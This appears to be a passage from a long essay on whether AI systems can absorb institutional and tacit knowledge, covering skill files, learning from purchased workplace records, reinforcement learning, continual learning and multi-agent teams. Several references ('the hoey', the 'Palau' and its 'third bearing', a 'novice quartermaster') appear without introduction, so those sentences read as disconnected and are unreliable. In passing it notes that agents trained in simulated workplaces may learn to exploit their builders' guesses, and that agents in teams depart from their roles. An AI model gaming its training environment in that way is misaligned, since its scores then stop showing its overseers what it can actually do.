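### Why developers move procedures into files

Developers increasingly write out procedures for models, which they would have little reason to do if training put those procedures reliably into the weights. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, April 2026) traces a shift in where developers put an agent's abilities. At first they mainly changed the weights, then they concentrated on the prompt. Now much of their effort goes into the harness, the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools, instructions and permissions.

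van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook written for a graduate course, build the same idea into their definition, in which an agent is a language model plus a harness. They also see a growing role for learning while a model is in use, as opposed to during training.

Procedures often go into skill files, which are written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. A skill file usually contains the steps of a task, advice for choosing between alternatives, and limits on what the agent may do. To save space, the agent may at first see only the skill's name and a short description. If the skill seems relevant, the agent loads the conditions for using it, then the full instructions.

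Zhou and colleagues give several reasons for the shift. Changing one fact or rule in a model's weights requires more training or a direct edit, and both can damage other abilities. It is hard to find out why a model acted as it did when the relevant knowledge is spread over billions of numbers. One set of weights also has to serve millions of users with different rules.

Another reason to write procedures down is reliability. A model may know how to do a long task, but without written instructions it has to work out the procedure each time, so it may skip a step on one run and stop too soon on another. A skill file gives it the same steps every time. The review compares this to a shopping list, an example from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. The list replaces the task of remembering with the easier task of reading, without improving the shopper's memory. The hoey does something similar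 for the plotter on a ship.

Zhou and colleagues think files suit procedures that change often, that many agents share, or that somebody has to inspect and approve. They think weights are better for stable, general abilities, such as understanding language, because a model can use them without looking anything up. Files take time to find and read, and they take up room in the limited text a model can handle at once. With too many detailed instructions, an agent may carry out each one carefully and lose sight of the goal.

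Extra tools can cause a similar problem. In one SOP-Bench experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 37 percent of the tasks when it had only the six tools it needed, and on 20.8 percent after the researchers added 20 irrelevant tools.

The review is good evidence of what developers are doing, but weaker evidence of how much it helps. It doesn't measure the gains from different systems in a common way, and it acknowledges that most tests can't separate the harness's contribution from the model's. It also describes its account of why skill files work as mainly theoretical. Procedures can move between weights and files in either direction. As models improve, developers can remove parts of the harness, such as software that checks the format of output, which isn't needed once a model produces well-formed output by itself.

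### Does it matter where the procedure is?

The review seems to support the skeptics. It cites Hutchins and describes an agent with its harness as distributed cognition. If the best models still need written instructions and outside memory, a better artificial mind alone wouldn't accomplish much.

Proponents can answer that improvements don't have to be limited to the mind itself, because whoever copies the weights can also copy the skill files and the harness. A human institution can copy its manuals but not its experienced staff. Zhou and colleagues note that developers could share a skill written for one agent with a whole group, as long as the other agents have the tools it requires.

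Procedures may be easier to revise if they are kept in files rather than in a model's weights, because a developer or another agent can change a line in a file without retraining anything. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a model that had internalized the old policy did badly when a new one replaced it, whereas a model that read its rules from the prompt could be given new ones. Methods would go out of date quickly during an intelligence explosion, which would strengthen the case for keeping them in files.

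Where a procedure is stored makes some difference, because a file helps only a model that can follow it. Qwen-2.5-32B scored 1 percent even when given its instructions, and better training helped it far more than another document would have. If an AI system improved only its files, its progress might slow as it approached the limits of the model reading them. To get past those limits, it would have to train a better model, which requires computing power and experiments.

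Who writes the files and who judges the revisions matters more than whether the procedures are stored in files or in weights. According to Zhou and colleagues, writing instructions by hand is still the most common and stable way to create skills, and people still do most of the revising after failures. In those cases, the AI system hasn't absorbed the work of maintaining the procedures. The same would be true if people prepared training data to put those procedures into the weights.

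There are early attempts to give agents this work. An agent can extract a reusable procedure from records of its own successes, or propose a change to its harness after a failure and test it in an isolated environment. Such tests may be quick in software, but an agent that revises a hospital's procedures still has to wait for results from patients. Bad revisions can also compound. Zhou and colleagues warn that a false entry in an agent's memory can lead to a flawed skill, which produces more misleading records when the agent uses it.

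They also expect shared skill files and standards to start working like institutions themselves. Agents that rely on the same files will need to control versions and permissions and track where changes come from. This is close to Hanson's view that AIs would need institutions of their own. Putting procedures in copyable files makes them easier to spread, but they still need to be kept correct.

### Large models as cultural technologies

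A different objection is that an AI with all this text is still mostly passing on what people know. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to see them primarily as intelligent agents. They compare the models to earlier technologies such as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

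On this view, it is unsurprising that a model can reproduce the procedures in a manual. Libraries have always preserved procedures, and a model makes them much easier to find, combine and adapt. But adding books to a library would not start an intelligence explosion, and by the same reasoning, neither would giving a model more written procedures. The model depends on people to work out new procedures, try them and write down the results. If people stopped, its knowledge of how institutions work would gradually go out of date.

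This supports the proponents' claim that models can take in a great deal of institutional knowledge, and it explains well why models are useful. But it challenges their claim that a model that has taken in this knowledge can carry on without the institution. Proponents need a further argument for that second claim, and they can't get it from the size of the training text.

The comparison has limits. Bureaucracies, one of the article's own examples, store information, but they also apply rules to cases, record what happens and revise the rules. An agent with a harness can do some of this too, so calling a model a cultural technology doesn't show that it must remain passive. AlphaGo Zero, though not a language model, learned without human examples because it had a fast and reliable score.

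The dispute would be easier to settle with evidence of agents creating procedures that work better than any in their training text. Voyager, an agent that Zhou and colleagues describe, may be a small, early example. It explores the video game *Minecraft*, writes its own procedures as code, tests them and saves the ones that work so it can use them again. But players have published many guides to *Minecraft*, so it is hard to tell how much Voyager discovered and how much its underlying model had already read.

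## Learning practices that were never written down

Training a model on every manual in an organization may not be enough for it to learn how the organization works. Manuals describe how somebody once expected the work to be done, and the people who do it often depart from them. This is the main objection to the idea that AI can absorb institutions by reading, and decades of fieldwork support it.

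The anthropologist Julian Orr followed the technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). Xerox's manuals led from an error code through a series of tests to the part that needed replacing. The manuals worked for faults their writers had foreseen, but machines also failed in other ways. In one case, a machine kept displaying an error code that pointed to the wrong component. When the manual didn't help, the technician and a more senior specialist traded stories about other machines until the stories suggested where the fault was. Technicians also told such stories over meals, which helped spread what each had discovered.

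The management scholar Ruthanne Huising (2019), in *Can you know too much about your organization?*, found a similar gap across whole companies. She studied six project teams in five organizations, four of them Fortune 500 companies. Each team had to redesign a major operation, such as claims processing, and began by mapping it. Team members followed the work from start to finish, watched colleagues do it and noted who passed what to whom. They had worked at their companies for about 14 years on average, but the maps surprised them. One manager had assumed that somebody designed a process, but found "a series of random events that somehow came together". Another said the company employed people to step in wherever a process failed, and called them "walking glue sticks".

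Huising's paper on the study, *Moving off the Map*, explains that employees kept recreating the organization through their dealings with one another, although they had thought of it as a stable design. Until the teams drew their maps, no accurate description existed for a model to read.

Decisions can be just as hard to reconstruct. In 1972, Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed the garbage can model of organizational choice, with universities as their main example. In their model, problems, favorite solutions, people and occasions for deciding arrive more or less independently, and timing largely determines which of them come together. A department may buy new software because someone who likes it attended the budget meeting and the person who would have objected was away. The minutes would record the purchase and a sensible reason for it, so an AI trained on them would learn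 that reason but not the effect of who attended.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A rider leaning at an angle θ at speed v has to steer along a curve of radius

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At five meters per second and a lean of ten degrees, the radius is about 14 meters. Most cyclists have never seen this formula, and somebody who memorized it would still fall off.

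The sociologist Harry Collins thought that "tacit" covered several different things, and in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he separated three kinds.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that the other person needs to hear it. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none had succeeded from published descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser. Xerox later showed that technicians could write down some of this knowledge. They submitted repair tips to its Eureka system, and experienced colleagues checked the tips before they were made available to everyone else.

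*Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collins didn't see it as a barrier to machines. A person can't calculate and steer quickly enough to use the formula for balancing, but a machine may be able to.

*Collective* tacit knowledge comes only from taking part in a society. To ride a bicycle in traffic, a person needs balance but also has to know what a driver's glance means and which rules people in that city expect each other to bend. These conventions change without anyone announcing it. Collins considered this kind of knowledge the real obstacle for AI because he saw no way to give it to a machine without making the machine a member of the society.

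All three kinds occur at work. A technician may know that a certain error code is misleading, recognize a worn part by touch, and sense when a customer wants an explanation more than a repair.

### Learning from traces of the work

Proponents can answer that a model could learn know-how without anyone explaining it. The model could study records of people using that know-how, practice until its own methods give good results, or learn on the job like a new employee.

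Records of work include chat transcripts, emails, code changes and screen recordings. A model trains on these in the same way as on manuals, but they come from people doing the work. If experienced support agents usually ask an angry customer one short question before they suggest anything, a model can learn from the transcripts when they do this, even if none of them could have stated the rule.

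The best evidence that AI can learn unwritten practices comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who handled support chats for a Fortune 500 software company. The company introduced an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 in stages, which allowed a comparison between agents who had it and those who didn't yet. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the human agent could use, edit or ignore.

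*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes how developers adapt AI assistants to a company. Developers often ask for recordings of the company's top performers, and the transcripts may be labeled to show which replies came from them. Training can then favor the habits of the best agents over those of the average agent.

With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

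When the AI assistant broke down, customer-support agents who had followed its suggestions closely still worked faster than they had before it arrived, so they must have learned something from it. The less skilled agents also began to write more like the skilled ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant was spreading the best agents' practices. That is plausible, but it may not explain the whole gain. The assistant also improved the agents' English, and GPT-3, the model behind it, could have learned good English from any well-written text.

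The agents remained responsible for every conversation, so the company hadn't absorbed their role. On topics with too little training data, the assistant might offer no suggestion. The best agents relied on it more over time, although this made their work slightly worse. The know-how in the transcripts still came from people, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions of the model may be less able to solve new problems if the best agents contribute fewer ideas of their own.

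*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports more mixed results from a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. AI assistance sped up agents' replies and improved the service interaction, but it didn't improve how well agents resolved customers' problems, and it disrupted the top agents' work.

AI companies are nevertheless paying for records of ordinary work. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), Google outbid the data company Mercor in August 2026 for the internal data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines. Google offered $10 million for the data, which includes 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, has handled more than 150 sales through a platform it opened in April.

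A Chinese news report, ifeng's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), gives an example of what buyers hope to find in a failed company's records. An employee reports in a support ticket that they can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause in the company chat, someone emails the solution, and the code repository shows what they changed. Together these records show how the company fixed the fault, a process that may not be described in any manual.

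But if the engineers had talked at somebody's desk, only the ticket and the code change would remain. Sellers also remove information that identifies people. Jacobs's *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* reports that SimpleClosure does this. Removing it protects employees, but it could also hide whom they turned to for help with which problem. Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* raises the question of whether a company that went out of business is a good one to learn from. The prices show that developers expect such data to be useful, but according to Newsroom America, no company has published a test comparing it with the alternatives.

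### When employees don't want to leave traces

Employers can also record their staff doing things that people rarely bother to describe. In April 2026, Meta announced a program to collect its US employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and occasional screenshots. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training* reports that the company wanted its models to get better at basic computer use, such as choosing from dropdown menus.

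NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that more than 1,800 employees then signed a petition against the program. In late June an engineer discovered that staff across the company could access the recordings, which included private conversations, and Meta switched the program off within hours. Meta's chief technology officer reportedly said in July the data had been more useful than expected, while a manager said Meta had not trained its latest models on the data. Mathur (2026), in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, writes that Meta still hadn't explained how it used the data, and that the program remained suspended two months later.

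The survey experiment by Cullen and colleagues suggests that such resistance could affect what a model can learn. More than 80 percent of the 1,039 employed Americans they surveyed said they knew things about dealing with clients or managing projects that weren't in their employer's documents. All participants watched a video about what AI can do at work, but only one group's version explained that employers can train such systems on records of employees. That group was more inclined to refuse monitoring and to leave its work undocumented. Among people who had useful information in private messages or in their own AI prompts, the informed group was about 6 percent less willing to share any of it.

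The effect is small, and the paper is a preliminary draft based on what people say they would do. But it points to a problem that better algorithms won't solve. Some relational knowledge stays unwritten because the people who have it benefit from keeping it to themselves, and the prospect of automation gives them another reason to do so.

### Training on results

A developer might not need to learn how people do the work. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI in organizations, argued this in *The Bitter Lesson versus the Garbage Can* (One Useful Thing, 2025). The "bitter lesson" comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that general methods with more computing power repeatedly outperformed programs into which AI researchers had built human knowledge. Mollick suggests that the same could happen in organizations. A company would define a good sales report and train an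 AI to produce one, without first finding out how its staff write them. He retells Huising's story of a CEO who put his head on the table when he saw the map of his company. If the bitter lesson holds, the CEO need not despair, because he only has to recognize good output.

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A simple version changes the weights θ after each attempt by

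Δθ = η (R − b) ∇ log p_θ(attempt)

Here R is the attempt's score, b is the average score of a batch of attempts at the same task, and η sets the size of the change. The last term is the direction to move the model's weights to make that attempt more likely. If two of eight spreadsheets are correct and score 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25. R − b is then 0.75 for the correct attempts, which become more likely, and −0.25 for the failures, which become less likely. The formula contains nothing about how a person would have made the spreadsheet.

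If all eight attempts fail, R − b is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail every attempt in about 94 percent of batches of 64. So this kind of training works best on tasks the model can already do sometimes, often because it learned from human text. Mollick's main example is OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which he says learned from ratings of its finished work. But the agent started as a language model, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had learned a great deal from people before it began to practice.

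Training on results, like self-play, also needs scores that arrive quickly. A company that judged its sales methods by annual revenue, for example, would get only one score a year.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), a reply to Mollick, argues that the score itself is the harder problem. Most organizations struggle to say clearly what they want, and when they turn their aims into numerical targets, people learn to hit the targets without serving the aims.

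The third bearing on the *Palau* matters only when somebody has made a mistake. If a developer scored a navigation system on how quickly it marked an acceptable fix, and mistakes were rare in training, training would favor dropping the third bearing. A large penalty for running aground would help only if the system encountered groundings, or realistic simulations of them, often enough to learn from them. One reader of Mollick's essay, a consultant to nonprofit organizations, similarly argues that a meeting that produces nothing may still hold a team together, and nobody would think to include that in the score.

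Mollick leaves open whether the bitter lesson will hold for organizations. In a small comparison, he gave the same charting task to ChatGPT agent and to Manus, an agent with carefully handwritten instructions. ChatGPT agent used better sources and produced a working spreadsheet, while Manus's had errors. This is some evidence that training on results can replace a developer's instructions, but little evidence about whether it can replace a department's habits.

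Developers now use purchased workplace messages and documents to build simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement learning gyms, where agents can practice tasks many times. According to Jacobs, leaders at the AI company Anthropic have discussed spending up to $1 billion on these gyms. An agent in a gym can try methods the original employees never used. But the records don't show how a colleague would have reacted to a request that nobody made, so the gym's builders have to guess, and the agent may learn to exploit their guesses.

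### Learning on the job

Employees learn most unwritten practice by working alongside others and being corrected. When the novice quartermaster forgot the time needed to return to harbor, a colleague saw what he had misunderstood. Standard language models can't retain such a correction for long, because their weights don't change while people use them. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong.

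Many agents keep such notes in the memory and skill files that their harness supplies. This is often enough for relational knowledge. An agent can write "this error code usually means a fault in another part" and read the line next time. But a note is itself a written procedure, so this way of learning fails for know-how that nobody can put into words.

Continual learning, in the stricter sense, means updating the weights from new experience without losing old abilities. Because the same weights serve many skills, training on new cases can damage what the model learned earlier, and the loss on the new cases doesn't penalize that damage. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but this takes more computing power and requires them to know which abilities to protect.

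In a 2025 experiment called SEAL, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. The model then answered 47 percent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the text again, compared with 33.5 percent for a model trained on the passage alone. But as the model studied one passage after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

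Commercial products can update a model often if the skill is narrow. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit several times a day, based on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. Knowing when not to make a suggestion is a good example of tacit knowledge, and the model learned it without anyone stating a rule. But Cursor had ideal conditions, with more than 400 million requests a day and immediate acceptance or rejection by the user, whereas a new employee has to learn a department's practices from a few dozen corrections, some of them unspoken.

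### Hayek and knowledge of time and place

Arguing against central planning in 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out that much useful knowledge is about passing circumstances. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to leave half empty. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) explains that Hayek thought no planner could gather this "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" quickly enough, so decisions had to be left to people on the spot.

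Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI makes more of this knowledge transferable. It can read old records, learn skills from recordings of experts, and find patterns that no person would notice. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn such preferences from its sales data.

In a model of a business with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain, each café is worth something only in combination with knowledge of its neighborhood. If only the manager can have this knowledge, the business does better when she also owns the café, because ownership gives her more reason to learn local tastes. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters could own both cafés.

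Let V be what a little more investment by the manager is worth when she and headquarters run her café together. Headquarters can multiply this by λ if it coordinates both cafés, while the manager could realize a share α of it alone. The parts of her incentive that depend on who owns the cafés are then λV/6 under central ownership and V/6 + αV/2 under local ownership. The first is larger if

λ > 1 + 3α

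If she could realize a fifth of the value alone, central ownership would be better if coordination increased the return on her effort by more than 60 percent. It could also be better with a smaller increase.

The model assumes that AI can transfer the knowledge, so the algebra is not evidence that it can. For evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig rely partly on the customer-support study. They accept that AI handles rare situations less well and that people are still better at reading faces and voices, but they expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters also has tacit knowledge, for instance about marketing and supply chains, so AI could equally help local owners do without headquarters. Whether the knowledge moves to headquarters or to local owners affects who ends up in control, but it makes little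 difference to the question of absorption, as long as AI can transfer it.

Hayek's point applies more strongly to a model that relies on what it learned in training. A model trained on last year's shipping records may know which routes tend to have spare room, but not that a particular steamer is half empty this morning. For that it needs live data, which someone or something has to supply. Sales records also leave out demand for things a shop doesn't stock, such as peppermint ice cream, though the person at the counter may have heard three people ask for it.

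### How far each answer reaches

The three answers differ in which of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge they can reach.

| | Relational | Somatic | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from traces | Yes, if someone recorded the work and the workers didn't hold back | In part, since a recording shows a movement but not what the hand felt | Customs as they were at the time of the recording |
| Training on results | Often, by finding another method that scores well | Yes, for a machine with a suitable body or an accurate simulator | Only as far as the score reflects what people expect |
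| Learning on the job | Yes, and written notes are often enough | Only if practice changes the weights or the controls | The best chance, if people let the AI take part and correct it |

Collective knowledge is the most disputed kind. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins argued that no computer would become fluent in a natural language and pass a demanding Turing test unless it was fully embedded in human society. Language models have since become fluent by training on text, without being brought up among people. This counts against at least part of his argument, although he could reply that the text is a product of social life and that the models' fluency comes from the people who wrote it.

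Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine specialists tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two picked Collins. So a person can learn much of a community's knowledge through conversation alone. But Collins learned from people who could correct him, and the test measured what he could say about experiments, not whether he could run one.

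An AI that learned a department's customs from its messages would have a similar kind of knowledge, but that knowledge would start to go out of date once the recording stopped. To keep up, the AI would need people to continue dealing with it and objecting when it got something wrong. If AI systems did all of a department's work, they might develop their own customs for dealing with each other and no longer need the old ones. Those new customs wouldn't help them deal with customers, patients or courts, whose expectations would still be human ones.

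## Filling every role with copies of a model

A company that wants a second engineer as good as its best one has to find, hire and train a person, and may never succeed. If the best engineer were a program, the company could run another copy, or a thousand, for the price of the computing power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks even people who expect human-level AI soon overlook this. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines a company in which AI does all the work, including the management.

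Patel says he is only 25 percent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will operate. He also starts from the large assumption that AI can already do basically anything a person can do, and considers what would happen to organizations after that.

### Patel's automated firm

Google could start by copying an AI model to get a million software engineers with the skill and judgment of its most celebrated ones. Because one round of training would serve every copy, the company could afford to give the model far more education than any person gets. It could also copy a whole team of AIs that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once.

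Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow what 200,000 employees are doing, so Patel suggests replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an "AI Sundar". Together, the copies could review every change to the code and answer every customer. Patel expects this to end the principal-agent problem inside the firm, which arises when employees' aims differ from their employer's.

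Next, the firm's central AI would send out specialized copies and merge what they learned from customers and engineers. A human chief executive mostly sees filtered reports of such information. Patel thinks the copies could exchange their internal representations directly, without putting them into words, and so would hardly ever misunderstand each other.

Because it is made of software, a firm like this could also evolve by copying its best department and closing its worst. Patel takes this point from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that they consist of people, whom nobody can copy.

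Copying is the most convincing part of the argument. A navy has to train new plotters for every crew, whereas a model that had learned to plot could be copied to every ship. But copying doesn't help a model learn to plot in the first place, and Patel skips that difficulty by assuming that the copies already have the best engineers' tacit knowledge. Merging is more speculative. Agents can already leave each other written notes, but combining what they've learned into one set of weights could cause catastrophic forgetting.

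Patel thinks the firm would still need profits and losses to correct its internal plans, which might drift away from what customers want. He also expects the principal-agent problem to return in a worse form, between AI managers who know everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing.

### Judges, attorneys and other slots

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give a more general reason to think that AI could take over roles. They write that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. An agent only has to be able to do what its role requires. If they are right, a developer doesn't have to reproduce a particular judge's memories or way of running a hearing.

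From this, Evans and his co-authors reach a very different conclusion from Patel, whose company runs as the product of a single mind. They think a single mind improving itself is almost certainly the wrong picture of an intelligence explosion, and they expect growth to come from mixed societies of people and AI systems. An agent with a hard problem might split into several copies, give each a part of the problem and recombine the results, while people direct some agents and work alongside others. Evans and his co-authors compare this to the growth of a city.

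They argue mainly from history that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new kinds of groups, not from better individual brains. Language let each generation build on the last one's knowledge, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the whole economy. James Evans also co-wrote the *Science* article that calls large models cultural technologies.

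The history is a weaker guide to AI than it may seem, because people couldn't copy a brain or make one larger, so only groups could grow quickly. The slot argument also doesn't show that people will keep any of the slots. If only performance matters, AI could fill all of them. Evans and colleagues say that humans remain in the loop, but their reason is mostly about good government. They argue that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, so some AI systems should audit others, with people in the system too. That is a reason to keep people in certain roles, but it doesn't show whether an AI society would stop working without them.

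### A debate inside one model

Evans and his co-authors also rely on an experiment that two of them helped to run, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). It studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers collected these chains for 8,262 problems and had another AI model label them. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, asked and answered their own questions, changed viewpoint and contradicted themselves much more often than ordinary models, even in texts of similar length. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the labeling model counted seven distinct voices. One of them objected that a proposed wording added an idea that wasn't in the original.

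A pattern like this could be just a habit of style, so the researchers tested whether it affected accuracy. They used a smaller model of 8 billion weights that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and found a pattern of activity inside it that tends to appear with words like "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened or weakened this activity while the model played Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player has to reach a target using given numbers. For example, one way to reach 32 with 25, 30, 3 and 4 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

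Strengthening the pattern raised the share of correct answers from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. Strengthening other patterns helped much less, so the gain didn't come simply from disturbing the model. Among randomly chosen patterns, conversational ones did about 4 percentage points better than the others.

But weakening the same pattern only lowered the score to 23.8 percent. The model also checked its results far more often when the pattern was strong, and in Countdown it is easy to check an answer and try again. The researchers' statistical analysis attributes part of the improvement to checking and similar habits, and a larger part to a direct effect. The direct effect is the part of the improvement that the listed habits don't explain, so it may not come from debate.

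A second experiment used reinforcement learning on a model with 3 billion weights. The reward depended almost entirely on correct answers, slightly on format, and not at all on conversation. The model still began to question and contradict itself more as its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent. The researchers also trained some models on dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems before reinforcement learning. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue group had reached 38 percent accuracy and the monologue group 28 percent. With a different small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 percent and about 18 percent. But a model that skipped the dialogues eventually caught up with the one that had trained on them.

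Evans and colleagues tested the causal effect of conversational structure in small models, on arithmetic puzzles and on spotting false political headlines. For graduate-level science questions and other hard problems, their evidence is a correlation, although they write that conversational structure "causally accounts" for reasoning models' advantage on hard tasks.

Even if the finding holds more widely, it supports Patel's view at least as much as his critics'. A model that raises its own objections does for itself what people usually rely on colleagues to do. The voices in one chain of thought all have the same information. On the *Palau*, for example, discussion at the chart table could not have supplied the bearings from the two sighting stations.

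### How a coordinator builds a team

Developers run several copies of a model separately so that each has different information. In the most common arrangement, one agent, called the coordinator or orchestrator, receives the task and splits it into parts. It writes a brief for each part, and the harness starts another agent with that brief, some background material and a set of tools. The brief and tools determine which role a copy fills, such as lawyer or accountant. Each agent works until it has something to report. The coordinator reads the reports, may send some back, and combines the rest into an answer.

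Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give an example from financial analysis. A single agent with a question about a merger searched the news, looked up company filings, and followed one lead after another for five more turns, but its research was still too narrow. In the team version, one agent covered news and regulation, another covered the filings, and a third worked out how the merger would affect operations. A coordinator then combined their findings.

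The coordinator learns only what fits in those reports. Suppose the agent with the filings sees a loan that falls due in March, and the agent with the news sees that regulators won't decide until May. Each fact looks minor by itself, so both agents might leave it out, and the coordinator wouldn't learn that the company may run out of money before the decision. A single agent that read both documents could have connected the two facts. Kim, Gu and colleagues call this loss a coordination tax.

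### Which tasks gain from a team

The same researchers measured when the benefits of a team outweigh its overhead. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. Single agents and teams had the same instructions and tools and roughly the same total amount of computing, so each team had to divide its computing among its members.

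| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Best of the four team designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 63% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Fixing reported software faults | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Working through a command line | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting items in *Minecraft* | 57% | 28% | 35% |

The teams nearly doubled a single agent's score in financial analysis, where the parts of a question don't depend much on each other. In *Minecraft*, every team design did much worse than a single agent. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks of diorite in the grid and crafts the wall. The teams gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although any one agent could have done the whole job in three turns. On average, across all the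 tasks and designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents.

Patel could fairly object to the equal budgets, because a company that hires four analysts doesn't split one salary between them. His automated firm would likewise buy more computing power for each new copy. The experiment shows that dividing up the work makes it less efficient, but not that a larger budget would be wasted.

The cost does rise quickly with the size of the team, however. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate the total number of turns T that n agents take as

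T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For ten agents, the formula gives about 157 turns, compared with an average of 7.2 for a single agent. The number rises because each agent has more agents to exchange messages with. The formula is only a rough guide, because it comes from averages over quite different designs and most teams in the study had fewer than ten agents. Human organizations deal with the same problem by limiting who has to talk to whom.

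Adding agents usually didn't help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. The researchers call this their most robust finding, but the evidence is mixed. In their strictest statistical check, the single agent's score still predicted performance, but the link between that score and the benefit of adding agents became only suggestive. On office tasks, one agent scored 63 percent, yet a team of equals did slightly better. If the pattern holds, better models will make some teams unnecessary, and AI would bypass the division of labor in those cases.

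Patel argues that the chief executive's role would justify the most computing power, perhaps $100 billion a year for a company like Google. In the study's web-search test, which mixed stronger and weaker models, teams with strong workers under a coordinator did better than teams with a strong coordinator. With Anthropic's models, a team with a weak coordinator and strong workers scored 42 percent, while an all-strong team scored 32 percent. This doesn't refute Patel, because a search task has little room for strategy, but it is a reason not to assume that ability matters most at the top.

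The best models in this study were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones have since overtaken them. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which teams of agents built web applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book about why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and in larger teams both the total and the amount per agent rose. Token use is a measure of cost, so it doesn't show whether teams of eight built the best applications or finished first. But the cost per agent started to rise at a team size far below Patel's million engineers.

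### Misunderstandings between copies

Patel expects copies to cooperate well because they want the same things. Yet agents with no rival interests still get in each other's way. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts read the records of teams working on more than 200 tasks. They found 14 kinds of failure, which they sorted into three groups. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) gives short definitions of these groups:

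- System design issues, such as an agent departing from its role or a team having no rule for when to stop
- Misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another has told it or drifting away from the task
- Poor verification, where nobody checks the result or the check is wrong

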